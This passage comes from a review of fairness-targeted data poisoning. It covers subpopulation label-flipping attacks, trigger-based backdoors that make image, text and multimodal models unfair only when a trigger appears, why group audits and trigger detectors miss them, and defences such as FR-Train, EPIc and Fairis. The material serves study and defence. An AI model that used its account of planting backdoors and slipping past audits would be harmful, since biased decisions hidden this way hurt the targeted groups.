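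In the simplest version, the attacker then takes examples of the chosen subpopulation from that other data, gives them all the same wrong label, and adds them to the training set. If the attacker adds as many examples as the training set already had from that subpopulation, about half of the subpopulation's training labels are wrong. The rest of the data keeps its correct labels, so a sufficiently flexible model can learn to predict the wrong label for that subpopulation alone.

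On Adult, where the clean model was 83.7% accurate, this amount of poison raised the error in the worst-affected subpopulation by 47 percentage points. The average increase was 21 points across the worst five and 15 points across the worst ten. Each subpopulation had only 10 to 100 examples, so the 47-point increase is probably partly due to chance. With twice as much poison, the largest increase was only 25 points, which also suggests noise.

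The damage also depends on how the clusters are formed. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, Jagielski and colleagues compared clusters based on the raw images with clusters based on a network's internal layers. Average damage to the five worst-hit clusters rose from 19 points with raw images to 33 points with the deepest layer they tested. A network can most easily learn to treat groups differently when it separates them internally, which agrees with the results on medical images.

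They also proved that, under certain assumptions, models that make local decisions are inherently vulnerable to such attacks. In a nearest-neighbours model, for example, enough false labels in one cluster can change the decisions there and nowhere else.

### Why some subpopulations resist

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans measured how much poisoned data an attacker needs to target different subpopulations. They define the difficulty of an attack as the smallest poisoning ratio ε at which the model misclassifies at least half of the subpopulation. Their attacker first builds a target model that fails on the subpopulation but fits the clean data as well as possible, then adds examples that pull the real model towards the target.

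The first experiments used artificial two-dimensional data and linear support vector machines. When the two classes overlapped heavily, most subpopulations were easy to attack. In one such dataset, the hardest of four example subpopulations needed an ε of only 0.035. In a dataset with well-separated classes, the four examples needed an ε from just over 0.05 to just under 0.36, a sevenfold difference.

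The best predictor of how hard a subpopulation was to attack was the difference in loss on the clean training data between the clean model and the best available model that fails on that subpopulation. If the difference is small, the attacker can ruin predictions for the subpopulation while the model still fits everyone else about as well as before. A large difference makes the attack harder because any boundary that misclassifies the subpopulation also misclassifies many other people, whose correct labels counteract the poisoned data. The subpopulation's size did not predict difficulty, nor did the clean model's accuracy or loss on it.

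A small difference in total loss usually means a small difference in overall accuracy, so the subpopulations that take the least poison to harm tend to be those where the harm is hardest to see in overall accuracy.

Rose and colleagues found the same relationship on Adult. They formed 4,338 subpopulations by combining up to three characteristics and keeping only people who earned $50,000 or less. The clean model already misclassified at least half of the people in 1,602 of them, which left 2,736 to attack. Two groups of women in clerical jobs differed only in recorded relationship status. They were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly. Attacking the group marked "not in family" required an ε of 0.07, or about 1,100 poisoned examples, while attacking the one marked "unmarried" required 0.02, or about 310.

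Among subpopulations of similar size that the clean model classified perfectly, attacks were generally easier when more people with the same characteristics had the other label, earnings above $50,000. Those high earners already pull the model towards the prediction the attacker wants. But difficulty varied widely even among groups with similar proportions of high earners, so an auditor could not reliably identify the vulnerable groups from those proportions.

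These attacks made the model predict high incomes for people with low incomes. That benefits the subpopulation if a high-income prediction is favourable, as it would be in a credit decision. An attacker may find it easier or harder to make the same group's predictions less favourable. The measurements also cover only linear models, so the difference in loss may predict vulnerability less well in deep networks.

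## What audits and defences catch and miss

Most of the attacks described so far change how a model treats ordinary cases, so a developer can look for them directly by running the finished model on clean test data and comparing the selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate across groups. This check could expose both the missed pneumonia in the X-ray study and the compensation pattern.

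The check finds a gap but not its cause. Models trained on clean COMPAS data already have a sizeable gap, and a developer who is used to it might think a somewhat larger one is a property of the data. To recognise poisoning, the developer needs a comparison, such as a model trained before the suspect records arrived.

### What a group-by-group check needs

To check for a gap between groups, the developer has to know who belongs to which group, and many lenders do not. The group records also have to be accurate. Jo and colleagues' attack hides a gap by changing a few of them, and an audit that takes its test data from the same altered database could miss the gap.

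The labels in the test data must also be correct. Take the bank from the first section, whose model approves 54 of the 60 good borrowers in group A and 40 of the 50 in group B. If the test data wrongly lists five of the ten refused good borrowers in group B as defaulters, the group's true positive rate appears to be 40/45, or 0.89, and the measured equal opportunity difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.01. The approval rates stay at 0.70 and 0.45 because they do not depend on the labels, so an audit that also compares these rates is harder to mislead. Developers often set aside a random fifth of their data as a test set. If the data was already poisoned, the test set will contain about the same proportion of poisoned records as the rest.

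The third condition is enough people. For a true positive rate t measured on n people who deserve the favourable prediction, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(t(1 − t)/n).

| People with a positive label | Margin around a true positive rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 23 (the smaller group in a German Credit test set) | ±0.12 |
| 50 | ±0.08 |
| 200 | ±0.04 |
| 1,000 | ±0.02 |

Suppose an attack lowers a group's true positive rate from 0.9 to 0.8, and the auditor raises an alarm only when the measured rate falls outside the margin. With 50 positives, the auditor would miss the attack 44% of the time. Testing more people from the other group hardly helps, because most of the error in the measured gap comes from the smaller sample. If a group makes up a tenth of applicants and half its members would repay, the auditor needs a test set of 1,000 people to get 50 positives from that group, and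 20,000 to get 1,000. Small groups are therefore hard to audit, and harm to them also shows least in overall accuracy, because they make up a small share of the people it averages over.

An auditor who does not know which group to suspect could test each of Rose and colleagues' 4,338 Adult subpopulations separately, but at the 95% level this would produce about 217 false alarms even if nobody had poisoned the data. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the real attacks.

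### Models that are unfair only when a trigger appears

An audit covers only the kind of input it uses. Poisoning can plant behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger, which is a pattern such as a mark on an image or an unusual phrase. *TrojFair* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used triggers to make image classifiers unfair, and *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) did the same for text. Their models behave much like unpoisoned ones on ordinary inputs, but when the trigger appears, they make many more mistakes about one chosen group than about everyone else.

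The table shows the range of results, in percentage points, across the two or three models tested on each dataset. The gap is the difference in accuracy between the chosen group and everyone else.

| Task and grouping | Accuracy lost on clean inputs | Gap on clean inputs | Gap with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age from face photographs, by gender | 0.1–1.1 | 1.0–1.3 | 50–59 |
| Skin conditions, by skin tone | 0.2–0.5 | 4.5–6.7 | 54–58 |
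| Skin lesions, by age | 0.3–0.4 | 12.5–13.7 | 66 |
| Toxic comments, by religion discussed | 0.3–1.5 | 2.1–3.2 | 43–46 |
| Sentiment of short texts, by gender | 0.3–1.4 | 2.4–4.0 | 49–56 |
| News topics, by region discussed | 0.6–2.6 | 0.9–1.2 | 77–79 |

"Fair on clean inputs" here means about as fair as before the attack. The skin-lesion models had a 13-point gap even without poison, so a strict audit would have rejected them anyway. Both studies measure fairness only by accuracy. Because of compensation, their results do not show that the poisoned models would pass an audit of selection rates or error rates.

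Xue and colleagues also used the toxic-comment data to test a subpopulation attack that had no trigger. Accuracy fell from 89% to 71%, and the gap on clean inputs rose from 2.7 to 75.8 points. Checking the results group by group would have revealed this gap immediately.

Luo and Shu (2026), in *Anchoring Bias*, extended trigger-based attacks to multimodal models, which take both images and text. (Their method is unrelated to Mehrabi and colleagues' anchoring attack.) Their attacker controls the whole training process and publishes a finished model, so this goes beyond data poisoning. They tested whether the planted behaviour would survive further training by people who downloaded the model. On a skin-lesion dataset, the triggered gap between men and women was 49 points at release and still 28 to 33 points after two rounds of further training. By then, on clean inputs, the model was about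 95% accurate and the gap was at most 1.5 points. Versions of TrojFair and BadFair adapted to the same setting had triggered gaps of only 6 to 10 points after the two rounds.

At other stages, larger gaps on clean inputs could make the attack easier to detect. The skin-lesion model had an 8-point gap on clean inputs at release. On chest X-rays, one version had an 11-point gap on clean inputs after the first round of further training, not far below its 16-point gap on triggered inputs. Luo and Shu's clean-input table compares the three attacks with each other but not with an unpoisoned model, so it does not show how much of these gaps the attack caused.

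Tools that search a model for triggers have not reliably detected poisoned models. Xue and colleagues tested two published detectors on 50 clean and 50 poisoned text models, and the detectors classified 54% and 58% of them correctly. Both research groups also tried searching for triggers separately in each demographic group. This method correctly classified 50 to 60% of the image models and 70% of the text models, where guessing would average 50%. Each of these tests used only 20 models, and guessing would get at least 70% right about one time in seventeen. Luo and Shu found that filtering the training data and removing neurons each weakened their attack somewhat but did not eliminate it.

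Trigger-based attacks require more work from the attacker, who must get the trigger into people's inputs after the model is in use. Monitoring the model's decisions by group could reveal the harm if triggers were common. But if the trigger appears in 2% of a group's cases and lowers accuracy on those by 60 percentage points, the group's accuracy falls by only 1.2 points, too small a drop to notice among 1,000 cases.

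### Filters that discard genuine minority examples

A developer might instead try to remove poison before training by discarding unusual records, but this fails when the poison looks ordinary. The X-ray attack left every image unchanged, and Mehrabi and colleagues used only poison points that a filter would accept.

Filtering can also backfire, because members of a small group are unusual too. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Like Oil and Water* with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients resemble few others. They used two image datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and water birds photographed against land make up about 1% of the training images. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, and blond men make up about 1%. Poisoned images made up another 1 or 2%.

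EPIc removed nearly all the poison, but it also removed most of the rarest group. To isolate the effect of losing these examples, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues compared EPIc with a version that could not remove rare examples. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate.

| Dataset and attack | Worst-group accuracy: rare examples protected / ordinary EPIc | Overall accuracy: rare examples protected / ordinary EPIc |
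|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, trigger | 59.0% / 55.8% | 95.5% / 95.0% |
| Waterbirds, one subpopulation | 59.1% / 55.3% | 94.6% / 94.2% |
| Waterbirds, selected test images | 50.2% / 43.5% | 95.8% / 94.6% |
| CelebA, trigger | 54.8% / 40.5% | 93.9% / 94.0% |

With the defence in the last row, accuracy for the worst-served group falls by 14 points while overall accuracy stays the same, which is the result a fairness-targeted attacker would want. A developer who judged the defence by overall accuracy would miss this drop.

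That row is also the strongest evidence in the table. Each figure averages three runs, and the differences on Waterbirds are no larger than the variation between runs. The CelebA result comes from a random tenth of the dataset. The loss was 9 points with a fifth of the dataset, 4 with half and 2 with all of it, and the 2-point loss is also within the variation between runs. A tenth of CelebA contains only about 150 blond men, so the harm may be serious mainly when the rare group has few examples in absolute terms.

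### Methods that help rare groups and amplify poison

When nobody has recorded group membership, some methods try to help rare groups by giving more weight to examples that a model struggles to learn. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a first model, collects the examples it gets wrong, and repeats them many times in the training data for a second model. Mislabelled poison is also hard to learn, so the method repeats it too.

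When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues poisoned Waterbirds with a trigger, Just Train Twice selected 95% of the rarest group, 5% of the common groups and 98.5% of the poison for repetition in training. On CelebA, the trigger worked on 97.7% of test images after training with Just Train Twice, but on 0.3% when the researchers removed the poison from the repeated examples.

The subpopulation attack on CelebA is more directly relevant to fairness, because it is designed to harm one group. The table compares ordinary loss minimisation with Just Train Twice. Damage is the relative loss of accuracy in the attacked group.

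| Share of training data poisoned | Damage: ordinary / Just Train Twice | Worst-group accuracy: ordinary / Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1% / 6.3% | 41.1% / 83.3% |
| 1% | 0.1% / 14.1% | 45.0% / 77.9% |
| 2% | 0.3% / 46.8% | 45.6% / 48.2% |

With little poison, Just Train Twice roughly doubles accuracy for the worst-served group, which may be well worth the extra risk. Almost all of that benefit disappears with 2% poison.

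Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a high loss cannot distinguish poison from a genuine minority. Suppose a model gives the correct label an average probability of 0.95 in its easiest group and 0.30 in a rare group. If an attacker reverses the labels of some examples in the easiest group, the model gives those false labels an average probability of 0.05. The poisoned examples then have a typical loss of about 3.0, compared with 1.2 for the rare group, so a rule that flags high losses flags the poison first.

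In the example, the theorem requires the probabilities within each group to have a standard deviation below about 0.03 for this ordering to hold for at least 90% of pairs. Real predictions usually vary more than that, so the theorem explains the experimental results but doesn't show that every dataset must behave this way.

Combining the two kinds of method did not resolve the conflict. When the researchers used EPIc to choose which examples Just Train Twice should not repeat, they could not get the trigger's success rate below 1% without losing more than 35 points of worst-group accuracy. They suggest that a small, clean and balanced reference set might help a defence distinguish poisoned examples from those of under-represented groups, but warn that it could be hard to collect.

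### FR-Train: learning from a small clean set

*FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) builds a defence around a clean reference set. It trains a classifier against two other networks. The first learns to infer a person's group from the classifier's prediction, and the classifier learns to make this difficult, which evens out the groups' selection rates. The second learns to distinguish the training records, paired with the classifier's predictions, from clean records paired with their true labels. If poison distorts the predictions, the second network can tell the two sets apart, and the classifier learns to remove the difference. FR-Train also gives less weight to training records that look unlike the clean ones.

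In their test, Roh and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training data, all in one group, and chose them to lower accuracy as much as possible. The table gives the disparate impact ratio and then accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that the groups have equal selection rates. Adversarial debiasing and label bias correction are fairness methods with no protection against poisoning.

| Method | COMPAS: clean | COMPAS: poisoned | Adult: clean | Adult: poisoned |
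|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 / 67.4% | 0.45 / 63.1% | 0.33 / 84.7% | 0.19 / 81.9% |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.85 / 68.0% | 0.81 / 57.0% | 0.85 / 76.7% | 0.76 / 56.3% |
| Label bias correction | 0.87 / 67.1% | 0.84 / 67.1% | 0.83 / 82.5% | 0.76 / 79.2% |
| FR-Train | 0.84 / 67.6% | 0.85 / 67.0% | 0.83 / 82.4% | 0.85 / 80.9% |

FR-Train kept its selection rates nearly as even as before and lost little accuracy. On COMPAS, label bias correction did about as well without any clean data. When Roh and colleagues repeated the poisoned COMPAS test with ten random seeds, FR-Train's average accuracy was 65.3%, slightly below the 67.1% they report for label bias correction. The evidence for FR-Train is stronger on Adult.

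In the logistic regression row, an attack designed to lower accuracy, with its poison confined to one group, cut the ratio on Adult from 0.33 to 0.19 while lowering accuracy by less than three points. Chang and colleagues found no such widening of the gap between groups on Adult, but their attacker did not confine the poison to one group. Where an accuracy-targeted attacker puts the poison may matter, although on COMPAS the same one-group attack barely changed the ratio.

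FR-Train needs recorded group membership and a reference set with trustworthy labels. Roh and colleagues obtained the labels by paying online workers three cents an answer to guess, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend, then averaging up to 11 answers about each person. These labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression model's predictions, so roughly a third of the "clean" COMPAS labels were wrong. FR-Train still did almost as well with them as with the true labels, though selection rates were less even between groups (a ratio of 0.85 instead of 0.90). On synthetic data, a reference set 5% the size of the training set was enough. A reference set of 0.1%, at most two examples, made the results worse until the researchers reduced its influence.

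All these tests used poison meant to lower accuracy. The fairness-targeted attack by Jo and colleagues, which changes people's recorded group, did make FR-Train unfair. A plausible reason is that FR-Train evens out selection rates between the recorded groups, which don't match the real groups when some records are false.

### When many parties train one model

Federated learning lets banks or hospitals that cannot share their records train a model together. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which averages them and sends the result back. A dishonest participant can bias the shared model without tampering with anyone's data.

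EAB-FL (Meerza and Liu, 2024) and an attack by Kasyap and colleagues (2025) make models less fair by altering the model updates that a participant sends. They leave the training records alone, so they are not data poisoning in the sense used here. *Fairis* (Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues, 2026) reports that both attacks keep accuracy high enough to escape defences that look for inaccurate updates, and that Kasyap and colleagues' attack raised the gap in selection rates by up to 90% with one malicious participant.

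Ordinary defences for federated learning can also harm small groups. In Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues' experiments, taking the median of the updates instead of the average lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points, while overall accuracy rose slightly.

Fairis gives less weight to participants that report less fair models. Each participant measures the equal opportunity difference F of its own model on its own data and reports it to the server. The server then assigns a weight proportional to η − F, where η is slightly above 1. With η = 1.01, three participants with F values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 get weights of 0.47, 0.42 and 0.11. The server also limits the size of each update, because an attacker could otherwise make up for a low weight by sending a very large update.

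Trivedi and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that a participant's weight always falls as its reported gap rises but never reaches zero, so no participant's data is excluded entirely. The proofs concern the attacker's influence and do not guarantee that the shared model will be fair.

In the experiments, one of three participants trained its model to treat two groups differently. On Taiwanese credit-card data, the attacker received weights of 0.20 and 0.15, compared with an equal share of 0.33, in two attacks that lowered its model's accuracy by less than four points. On the Adult dataset, it received slightly more than an equal share in three of the four attacks. The honest participants' models were so unfair there that the attacker did not stand out.

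Lower influence also did not reliably help the honest participants. Under a strong attack on German Credit, their average gap was 0.36 with Fairis and 0.39 with ordinary averaging. On Adult they gained nothing. Trivedi and colleagues used three random seeds, and results varied widely between runs. They simulated an attack in the style of the two published ones but ran neither of the originals. They also did not run FairTrade, an existing method that contained Kasyap and colleagues' attack well when that team tested it, and they call this the most important missing comparison.

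Fairis depends on every participant, including the attacker, reporting its gap honestly. Trivedi and colleagues call this their sharpest limitation. An attacker willing to send a biased update would presumably also report a false gap, and the server cannot check it.

Reports can also be misleading even when they are honest. Suppose the shared model approves every good borrower at one bank, where 99 of the 100 good borrowers are men, and refuses every good borrower at another, where 99 of the 100 are women. Neither bank finds a gap in approval rates between its own good male and female borrowers, yet across both banks the model approves 99% of the good male borrowers and 1% of the good female ones.

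### Which defences have faced fairness-targeted poison

Few of these defences have been tested against attacks that make a model less fair while its accuracy holds. Mehrabi and colleagues reported wider fairness gaps even with anomaly filters in place. FR-Train failed against Jo and colleagues' attack. The re-encoding method of Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues kept the gap small, but its effect on accuracy under attack is unknown.

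Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test EPIc or Just Train Twice against poison designed to widen a gap between demographic groups. Their subpopulation attack comes closest, since it harms one chosen group. EPIc stopped that attack on Waterbirds, where the attacked group's accuracy hardly changed. EPIc might work less well against anchoring, because exact copies of a record have identical gradients and so are not isolated, but none of these studies tested this.

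Trivedi and colleagues tested Fairis only against a participant that deliberately trains a biased model. If an outsider instead poisoned an honest bank's records, the bank would measure its fairness gap on the poisoned data and could report too low a figure despite following every rule.
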